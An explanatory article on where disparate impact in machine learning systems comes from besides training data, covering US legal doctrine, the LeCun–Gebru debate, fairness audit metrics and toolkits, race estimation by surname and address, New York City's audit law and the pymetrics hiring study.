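# Where disparate impact in machine learning systems comes from besides the training data

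## What is disparate impact, and why is training data not the whole explanation?

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule, applied to everyone in the same way, puts members of one race, sex or other legally protected group at a disadvantage. The term comes from US employment law. Computer scientists adopted it for machine learning systems, which are programs that make predictions about people from patterns in records of other people. Banks use such systems to assess loan applicants, employers to sort CVs, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

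The best-known cause of disparate impact in these systems is skewed training data, the records engineers use to build them. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of the photographs come from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a program trained on them is worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. But people make many other decisions between collecting the records and turning down an applicant, and some of these widen or narrow the gap between groups even when the records stay the same.

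A disparity is any measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whatever its cause or justification. If a bank approves 60% of its white applicants and 45% of its Black applicants, the disparity is 15 percentage points, but that gap alone does not show that the bank is at fault. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a loan officer asks only Black applicants for a larger deposit. Disparate impact can occur even when everyone is treated the same way. Under US law, it is unlawful only if the organisation cannot justify the practice or could have avoided the harm.

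### The legal origin

The US Supreme Court established disparate impact as a legal wrong in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971; full text on FindLaw). Until 1965, the Duke Power Company openly confined Black employees at its Dan River power station in North Carolina to the Labor Department, where every job paid less than any job in the four operating departments. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, took effect on 2 July 1965. That same day, the company began to require a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for new hires in every department except Labor. Employees who wanted to transfer out of Labor needed a diploma or, from September, passing scores on two tests.

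These rules did not mention race, but their results differed greatly by race. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the ones Duke Power used.

An appeals court found no intent to discriminate and let the rules stand. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted the requirements without studying them, and white employees hired earlier without diplomas were still doing the work well and winning promotions.

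The disparity in this case had two causes. Segregated schools had given Black workers an inferior education, as the Court noted, and the company's new requirements made that difference a barrier to better jobs. Without the requirements, the same workers would have been eligible despite their schooling.

In 2009 the Supreme Court set out the resulting test in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. It has three steps:

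1. The person who complains shows that a practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer may defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that meets its legitimate needs with less disparate impact.

Congress wrote these burdens of proof into Title VII in 1991, and they are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Under the same provision, business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination. Other laws apply the idea to housing, and European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that US federal agencies have recently stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The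 concept and the three steps nevertheless remain the standard way to analyse the problem.

### One loan application, from target to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a loan from a lender that uses a machine learning system. The lender's staff have already chosen a target, the quantity the model will predict. They care about creditworthiness, but nobody can observe that directly, so they picked a stand-in they can record, perhaps whether a borrower repays in full within three years. They could have picked missed payments in the first year or the profit on the loan instead. This choice can matter a great deal, as it did when a hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were.

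Staff then assemble records of past loans and give each one a label, the recorded value of the target for that loan. They have to decide whether a borrower who paid late or renegotiated the terms counts as having repaid. They also select the features, the facts about each applicant that the model will use, such as income, existing debts and occupation. Tidying the records takes judgement too, since staff may fill gaps in credit histories with estimates or merge detailed occupations into broad groups.

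The next step is training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers choose the kind of model and define "closely" by writing an objective function, a formula that turns the model's errors into a single number for the computer to minimise. They usually train several versions and keep the one that performs best on records held back from training.

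When the woman's application arrives, the model gives it a score, say 0.64, which estimates the chance that she will repay. Managers have set the threshold above which the system approves a loan, so she gets the loan if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7. Managers also choose what happens after a low score, such as an automatic refusal, a smaller loan or a call from a loan officer. People then respond to the system's output. The officer may overrule the recommendation or accept it without opening the file, and the applicant may appeal if the lender has given her a way to.

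Engineers call a prediction positive when the model predicts that the condition in question holds, which here means that the applicant will repay. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 60, of whom 55 repay.

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 55 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Refused | 15 false negatives | 25 true negatives |

Suresh and Guttag observe that applicants have most reason to worry about false negatives, and lenders about false positives. The lender never learns which of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid, so it cannot count its false negatives. In fraud detection or crime prediction, however, a positive prediction counts against the person, so the false positive is the error that harms them.

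### The claim that a model only mirrors its data

A simpler view is that a model reflects its training data, and that better data would fix an unfair model. The best-known argument over this view took place on Twitter in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that takes a pixelated photograph and generates a sharp, realistic face that would match the photograph if shrunk. A user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. It also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Asian women white features, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*.

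Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", in an exchange that The Gradient collected. He attributed the bias to the mostly white faces that the network behind PULSE had learned from, and wrote that training exactly the same system on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of AI ethics at Google, replied that "you can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". She pointed to a tutorial she had recently given, in which she argued that fairness also depends on society and on how people use the technology.

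LeCun then said that he had never meant data *alone*, and listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the deployment. He still maintained that data was the primary source. He argued that engineers used to introduce bias when they designed features by hand, whereas modern networks derive their own features from raw inputs such as pixels.

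The Senegal argument is good reason to think the data mattered in PULSE, but it changes only the data, so we can't use it to tell how much the rest of the system contributed. Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, proposed the opposite comparison, in which the data stays fixed and the system changes. El Mhamdi suggested in a tweet, with no experiment to support it, that if the system were trained on the whole American population, switching the objective from average error to median error might make more of the generated faces look Black. Other critics pointed out that LeCun's preferred remedy, equalising how often each category appears during training, is itself a choice about the algorithm.

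In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker (2021), a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that everyone in machine learning accepts that a model's design affects its accuracy, so it would be odd if design had no effect on who bears the errors. A standard objective function rewards overall accuracy, regardless of how the errors are distributed across groups. Most datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. When a protected group is in the tail, any design choice that lowers accuracy on rare examples lowers it for that group.

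Hooker cited experiments in which engineers compressed a model to make it smaller, or limited and blurred the influence of individual records to protect privacy. Compression disproportionately reduced accuracy for less common categories of gender and age, and the privacy techniques did so for darker-skinned faces and people who tweet in African-American English. The length of training also matters, because networks learn rare and difficult patterns late.

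Hooker also argued on practical grounds that changing the model can be easier than repairing the data. To repair the data, an organisation must know in advance which characteristics will cause trouble and have reliable labels for them and for everything that could stand in for them, and few organisations meet both conditions. Hooker also thought that the mirror view gives model designers an excuse to treat bias as somebody else's problem.

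These experiments refute the claim that a model merely reflects its data, since the gap grew while the data stayed the same. But much of LeCun's position is still consistent with them. In most of Hooker's examples, the design choice hurts a group because the group is rare in the records, and Hooker concludes that the data and the design choice produce the harm together.

### Seven sources of harm

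Suresh and Guttag divide the causes more finely. They name seven, and call each a "bias" because the word is customary.

| Source | What goes wrong | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate records of an unequal world lead to harmful predictions | Data generation |
| Representation bias | The records include too few people from some group | Data generation |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real quantity, or a poorer one for some groups | Data generation |
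| Aggregation bias | Engineers fit one model to groups for whom the same facts mean different things | Model building |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices, such as the objective function, enlarge differences in performance | Model building |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success hides poor results for some group | Evaluation |
| Deployment bias | People use the system in a way that does not match the problem it was built for | Use |

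Three of the seven biases concern the data and four do not. An earlier draft, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, had only six. Suresh and Guttag later added learning bias, citing Hooker. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applied the list to systems that recognise people by their voices and traced all seven through their development.

Measurement bias can be called a data problem, but adding more data may not fix it. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses more of them in women, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and sees the model improve. The other builds a model to rate job candidates from their CVs, finds that it favours men, adds many more women, and sees no change. The labels in the second project were ratings that people had given to earlier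 candidates, so the new records carried the same prejudice. Both projects had "biased data" in the loose sense, but only the first was short of data, and the second needed a different label.

### Changing one decision at a time

To test whether a decision contributes to a disparity, an analyst can change only that decision, keep the collected records fixed, and measure the disparity again in the same way. If the disparity changes, the decision contributed to it. "Collected records" means everything the organisation already holds about past cases. The test also covers the choice of target, because a lender that switches its target from full repayment to missed payments changes every label but none of the records.

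Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, reproduce an example of this pattern. When training minimised the average error, the model's accuracy was 97% for the majority group and 58% for the minority. When training on the same data minimised the error of whichever group had the higher error, the figures were 83% and 82%. The gap fell from 39 points to 1, so the choice of objective had contributed to it. Accuracy for the majority also fell by 14 points, and the test cannot show whether that loss is worth accepting. Because the data were artificial, the example shows that an objective can have this effect, but not how often it does.

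The test is easiest to run in the middle of the process, where engineers can retrain a model and compare the results. To find out how loan officers would respond to a different screen, a lender has to show it to them.

Its main limit is that causes interact. Suppose a system's error rates differ by 10 points between two groups, partly because one group is rare in the training data and partly because engineers compressed the model. Leaving the model uncompressed cuts the gap to 2 points. Balancing the training data while keeping the compression also cuts it to 2, because compression mostly raises errors for rare groups. Each change removes 8 of the 10 points, so the shares attributed to the two causes add up to 160% of the gap.

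The sum can also come out too low. If income and postcode carry much the same information about applicants, dropping either one may not change the disparity, while dropping both reduces it. A change in the disparity is therefore evidence that a decision contributed, but the decision may have contributed even if the disparity stays the same. US employment law allows for this difficulty. A complainant must normally show which particular practice causes the disparate impact, but where the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the U.S. Code allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.

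## How do fairness audit tools measure a disparity between groups?

Fairness audit tools are programs that calculate disparities between groups, so an auditor can use them to compare a system before and after a change. The auditor supplies a table with one row per person. One column holds the system's decision or score, and another holds the person's group, such as their sex or race. If the organisation knows the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, a third column holds it. The tool calculates the same rate for each group and returns the rates along with the differences or ratios between them. For most measures, the auditor does not need access to the model.

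### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The simplest measures use only decisions and groups:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose an employer's screening system selects 240 of 400 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny.

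The ratio between two groups' rates depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a fraud detection system flags 4% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio for being flagged is 2% to 4%, or 0.5. The ratio for being cleared is 96% to 98%, or 0.98. Both ratios describe the same decisions and the same gap of 2 percentage points, so an audit should give the rates as well as the ratio.

### Practical and statistical significance

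A gap can also arise by chance. The usual check is the two-sample z-test, which compares the gap with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same probability of selection:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, the system selected 330 of 600 people, so p is 0.55. The square root is 0.043, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4.3 percentage points. The actual gap of 15 points is about 3.5 times as large, so z is about 3.5.

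By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If the groups had equal chances, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. A gap with a z of at least 3.5 would occur about once in 2,000 times.

With a tenth as many applicants, the employer might select 24 of 40 from group A and 9 of 20 from group B. The selection rates and the impact ratio would be the same as before, but z would be only about 1.1, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Selecting two more people from group B would raise the ratio to 0.92.

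The impact ratio measures practical significance, which is whether the gap is large enough to matter. A z-test checks for statistical significance by asking whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. With very large groups, even a small gap can easily be statistically significant. If a system selects 60% of 100,000 people in one group and 58% of 100,000 in another, z is about 9 but the impact ratio is 0.97.

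Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, counted a gap as adverse impact only if it had a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. They studied pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, and tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had an adverse impact on them.

Even where no real gap exists, about one in twenty tests will exceed 1.96 by chance, so running hundreds of tests produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged results. With the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact fell from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants.

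### Comparing scores

Some systems return a score and leave the threshold to somebody else. An auditor can compare the groups' scores directly with the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average score in group A − average score in group B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary from person to person. If the averages are 0.64 and 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.20, the standardised mean difference is 0.3. Some analysts use the standard deviation of everyone's scores and others use an average of the standard deviations within each group, so two audits are comparable only if their analysts used the same method.

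This measure lets an auditor compare models that score people on different scales, and it does not depend on a threshold. Because it ignores the threshold, the auditor can't use it to work out how many people in each group are rejected. A modest difference in average scores can produce a large gap in approvals if many applicants score close to the threshold.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people who work in or around US lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Some described using impact ratios and standardised mean differences together, and considering both practical and statistical significance. But lenders had no standard procedure, and regulators had not prescribed one. One lender compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not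 widen the historical gap. That comparison measures only what the model adds to the existing disparity, so a model that fully reproduces the disparity can pass.

### Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn

Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn are free Python toolkits that automate these calculations. Researchers at the University of Chicago built Aequitas, IBM created AI Fairness 360, and Fairlearn began at Microsoft. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) explained in *Aequitas* that researchers had proposed many measures of fairness without agreeing on which to use, and that practitioners had few tools for applying them. All three toolkits calculate selection rates and error rates, and now also include methods for reducing a disparity. They differ mainly in which groups they compare and how they present the result.

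The audit tool Aequitas takes a single table with a score column and at least one column for group membership. It needs a column of true outcomes only for measures based on errors. It divides each group's rate by that of a reference group, by default the largest. The user can instead choose a specific reference group or use whichever group has the lowest value on each measure. Aequitas can also test the gaps for statistical significance. The report then shows whether the model passed the audit. In the example in Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair, and a model that fails on any of the chosen measures counts as unfair.

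In AI Fairness 360, the user names a privileged and an unprivileged group. According to the toolkit's *aif360.metrics.ClassificationMetric*, the user provides one dataset of true outcomes and another of predictions, and gets back differences and ratios between the two groups. Besides comparisons between named groups, AI Fairness 360's *Getting Started* describes a search for subgroups that a model treats especially badly, and a measure of whether similar people receive similar results. That last measure requires people's features as well as the decisions about them.

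Fairlearn takes lists of true outcomes, predictions and group memberships. According to Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, the tool returns a table of rates for each group and, by default, summarises them by the largest difference and the smallest ratio between any two groups. The user does not have to pick a reference group.

The choice of reference group can change the result. Suppose a system selects applicants from three groups at these rates:

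| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Ratio to the largest group | Ratio to the most selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asian | 100 | 60% | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Aequitas would pass this system with the default reference group and a fair range of 0.8 to 1.25, because both ratios to the white group fall inside that range. The four-fifths rule compares Black applicants with Asian applicants, the group with the highest selection rate, and gives a ratio of 0.70. Fairlearn's smallest ratio is also 0.70. The result in AI Fairness 360 depends on whether the user names white or Asian applicants as the privileged group.

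The developers also disagree about using a fixed threshold to decide whether a disparity passes or fails. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* argues that the four-fifths rule has no validity outside US employment law, and that even there a failing ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. It also warns that users may mistake a passing ratio for legal protection. Aequitas can apply the same 20% tolerance to error rates, which the employment rule does not cover. A fixed tolerance makes reports easy to read, but the user still has to justify it for the decision at hand.

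These group measures can show that a system selects too few people from a group, but not which individual rejections were unfair. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring each applicant twice, the second time with protected characteristics and their close stand-ins set to the values of the privileged group. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it. On a public dataset of US census records, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest uncovered 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% for a review guided by group membership. However, Barach defined a harmed person as someone whose rejection the second scoring would reverse, so the test partly measures the method against itself. The method also misses any stand-in the auditor has not listed.

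### Measures that need true outcomes

Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal treatment. Fairlearn's developers use an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company chooses carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from another. It hires the same share of each group, so the impact ratio is 1, but more of its hires from the second group are unqualified, and their worse performance gives that group a bad record.

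To detect this, an auditor needs to know who was in fact qualified. Suppose the employer in the first example later obtains that information:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified, selected | 200 | 80 |
| Qualified, rejected | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified, selected | 40 | 10 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 110 | 90 |

The main error measures divide these counts in different ways:

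- The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the system selects. It is 80% in both groups.
- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the system selects. It is 27% in group A (40 of 150) and 10% in group B (10 of 100).
- The false discovery rate is the share of selected people who are unqualified. It is 17% in group A (40 of 240) and 11% in group B (10 of 90).

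Computer scientists call equal true positive rates across groups "equal opportunity". The system meets that standard, though its impact ratio is 0.75. It does not meet "equalised odds", which also requires equal false positive rates.

A score is calibrated for a group if it roughly matches the share of members with that score who turn out to be qualified. For example, about 70% of the members who score 0.7 should be qualified. Auditors usually check calibration by sorting each group's members into bands of similar scores and comparing the average score in each band with the share who were qualified. If 65% of group A and 50% of group B are qualified in the band around 0.65, the score is right for group A and too high for group B.

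Outcome-based measures are often calculated from fewer people than the size of the dataset suggests. Fairlearn's example contains 18 people in three groups, and the false positive rate is 100% in one group and 0% in another. That is the largest possible gap, but the 100% comes from two people and the 0% from one. Fairlearn can list the number of people in each group beside the rates, but a false positive rate is calculated only from the people in the group who are truly negative.

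An organisation often knows the outcomes for only some of the people it assessed. A lender, for example, can calculate the false discovery rate, which is the share of approved applicants who default, but not the true or false positive rate, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Even with complete outcomes, an audit can miss a disparity if the labels are wrong. Suppose the employer's supervisors wrongly labeled 25 qualified people in group B as unqualified, and the system rejected all 25. Group B then has 125 qualified applicants, of whom the system selected 80, so its true positive rate is 64%, compared with 80% for group A. An audit based on the supervisors' labels would count only 100 qualified applicants in group B and report no gap instead of the real gap of 16 points. A calibration check can miss the same problem, because a score can match the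 recorded labels perfectly even when those labels underrate one group.

Selection rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on the labels, but they also don't account for real differences in qualifications. Fairlearn's developers therefore suggest comparing selection rates when there is reason to distrust the data, and error rates when the historical labels are sound. The data alone can't show whether the labels are sound, so an auditor has to find out how people produced them.

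### Estimating race from surname and address

Every measure described so far requires the auditor to know each person's group, which organisations often do not know. Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data, and Bommasani and colleagues used only the self-reported race of the rest. This avoids guessing, but the results may not hold for people who did not answer.

US lenders commonly estimate race instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Black and colleagues found that a white paper from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had encouraged the practice by indicating that lenders could use the method to test for discrimination. It combines what a surname suggests about a person's race with what their address suggests:

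1. Look up the surname in the Census Bureau's table of common surnames, which gives the racial makeup of the people who have it.
2. For each racial group, calculate the share of its national population that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose an applicant named Smith lives in a Detroit neighbourhood with 200 white and 1,800 Black residents. About 71% of Americans named Smith are white and 23% are Black. The table leaves out other groups and rounds the national populations to keep the arithmetic short.

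| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Smith | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Residents of the neighbourhood | 200 | 1,800 |
| National population | 197 million | 38 million |
| Neighbourhood residents per million of the group | 1.0 | 47.4 |
| Product of the first and fourth rows | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| Estimated probability | 6% | 94% |

Based on surname alone, Smith was probably white, but adding the address reverses that estimate. If the neighbourhood had 1,800 white and 200 Black residents, the estimated probability that Smith is Black would be about 16%. The method assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

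An auditor who has only estimates of people's race can assign each person to the most likely group or split them between groups. If split, an applicant with an estimated 94% chance of being Black and 6% chance of being white counts as 0.94 of a Black applicant and 0.06 of a white one. With either method, errors in the estimates can make the measured gap too small or too large.

Suppose group A in the hiring example is white and group B is Black, so the true selection rates are 60% and 45%. Suppose also that 10% of the people the auditor labels white are Black, and 30% of those labelled Black are white. If these errors are unrelated to who was selected, the measured rates are 58.5% and 49.5%. The errors raise the measured impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.85, so the system passes the four-fifths rule.

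Mistakes in labelling race may also be related to selection. Suppose half of the 200 Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the system selected 35 of 100, and half live in mostly white neighbourhoods, where it selected 55 of 100. If the auditor labels the Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods as white, the selection rate is 35% for people labelled Black and 59% for people labelled white. The measured gap is 24 points instead of 15, and the ratio falls to 0.59. Counting each person partly in each group reduces this error but does not remove it. Without reliable records of race for at least some applicants, the auditor cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

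### What New York City requires an audit to calculate

New York City requires audits of hiring software but does not let auditors use inferred data on race or sex, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. An employer without enough records can use data from other employers that use the same tool, under certain conditions, or test data.

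The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio of each category, separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor must also state how many people they left out because their sex or race was unknown.

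The notice includes a worked example of a tool that screens CVs, in which the lowest impact ratio depends on the categories compared. It is 0.98 for women when the auditor compares only the sexes, 0.84 for Black applicants when comparing racial and ethnic groups, and 0.79 for Native American or Alaska Native women when comparing combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The tool selected 7 of the 17 applicants in this last group. Their ratio is below four-fifths, but z is only about 0.9, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

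If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. A category's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and its impact ratio is this rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category. In the notice's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 64.2% for Hispanic applicants and 37.5% for white applicants, so the white applicants' impact ratio is 0.58.

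Every audit uses the median score as its cut-off, but the employer's actual threshold may be far from the median. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, two groups can be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of an interview.

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. Because the cut-off is a percentage, it does not reliably remove small groups. In the CV example, the auditor could drop the ratio for the 17 women. In the culture-fit example, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men are 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor must include their ratio. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest scoring rate. The auditor must compare every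 other combined category against that rate.

The law does not require auditors to calculate error rates or calibration, so an audit can comply without data on true outcomes. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no specific standard for statistical significance. The law also does not require employers to take any particular action when the ratios are low, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

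## Why can a system pass an audit and still disadvantage a group?

A hiring system can pass an audit and still disadvantage a group, because the result depends on which decisions, people and data the auditor includes. Bommasani and colleagues found an example in pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. With all the applications combined, the selection rates passed the four-fifths rule, even though about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

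### How pymetrics built its models

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role, who were the positive examples, from random players in its database, who were the negative examples. Employers influenced the model mainly by choosing which staff would play.

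The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. A position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treated a missing recommendation as a rejection.

There was reason to expect small disparities, because the games do not ask for names, schools or hobbies that might reveal an applicant's race, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from every model it built. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained the models' training to avoid adverse impact.

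### What pooling hides

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and reported no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position. These are the results after the correction for running many tests:

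| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

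A gap is easier to detect in a popular position, which partly explains why the affected positions received a large share of applications. Some of the less popular positions may also have had gaps that the test could not confirm.

Pooling can hide gaps by cancelling them out. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
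|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each gap is statistically significant, with a z of about 2.9, but the pooled figures show no gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the pymetrics study, gives a similar example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

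Pooling can also hide a gap without any reversal. If a system selects 60% of both groups for nine jobs, but 60% of one group and 30% of the other for a tenth job of the same size, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%. This dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancelling does, since only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling hid adverse impact even among similar jobs. In computing and mathematical occupations, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, a pass, although 8 of the 48 positions had an adverse impact on them.

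Pooling selection rates across jobs can also create a gap. If two groups have equal chances in every job, but one applies mostly for jobs that are harder to get, that group's pooled selection rate will be lower. An auditor needs the figures for each job to tell these cases apart.

The pymetrics results have limits besides the missing data on race. The records end in 2022, and many applicants were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues also did not know how well the models predicted performance, or whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. The results therefore show that the recommendations had an adverse impact, but not that any employer broke the law. Other vendors' systems, especially those that read CVs, may behave differently.

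### Rejection by every employer

An auditor who examines one employer can't tell whether other employers are rejecting the same people. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. With an average rejection rate of 42%, independent decisions would have produced about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, received no recommendation. But at every number of applications, Bommasani and colleagues found more people rejected for all their positions than chance would produce.

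The decisions were not independent, partly because employers shared technology. About 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, so a person who failed at one company automatically failed at the others using the same model. More often the models differed but used the same inputs, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fabricated applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. But the economists had designed their CVs to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and weak applicants would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different vendor. Without a separate measure of ability, the researchers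 cannot tell how much of the repeated rejection came from the shared vendor.

At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants do not apply for every job. If they chose among positions related to those they had applied for, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

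### Small groups and untested combinations

A system can also pass because the groups are too small for a gap to reach statistical significance. For example, a gap between selection rates of 60% and 40% is significant only with about 50 or more people in each group. In the pymetrics data, 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little information to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, so those positions could not fail that test.

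Auditors can also miss a gap by testing sex and race separately. Suppose a system assesses equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with these selection rates:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1 for sex and 1 for race, but only 0.67 for Black women and for white men.

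When Bommasani and colleagues tested combinations of sex and race, they found that 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with an adverse impact on their group, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase arises because each group is compared with the most selected group, and the most selected combination of sex and race usually has a higher selection rate than the most selected race. Dividing people into combinations also leaves fewer in each group, which makes real gaps harder to confirm.

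### Choosing the model that tests best

Developers often build many models that perform about equally well and keep the one with the smallest disparity. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) warns that the chosen model's low disparity may be due to luck. The paper calls this problem d-hacking, short for discrimination-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers keep reanalysing their data until a result looks statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental.

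Suppose a company builds 20 models, each with a true gap of 10 percentage points, and its test measures each gap with an independent random error, typically about 4 points. The lowest measured gap will usually be around 2.5 points. If the company chooses that model and reports that figure, it will seem to have removed most of the disparity, even though the model's true gap is still 10 points.

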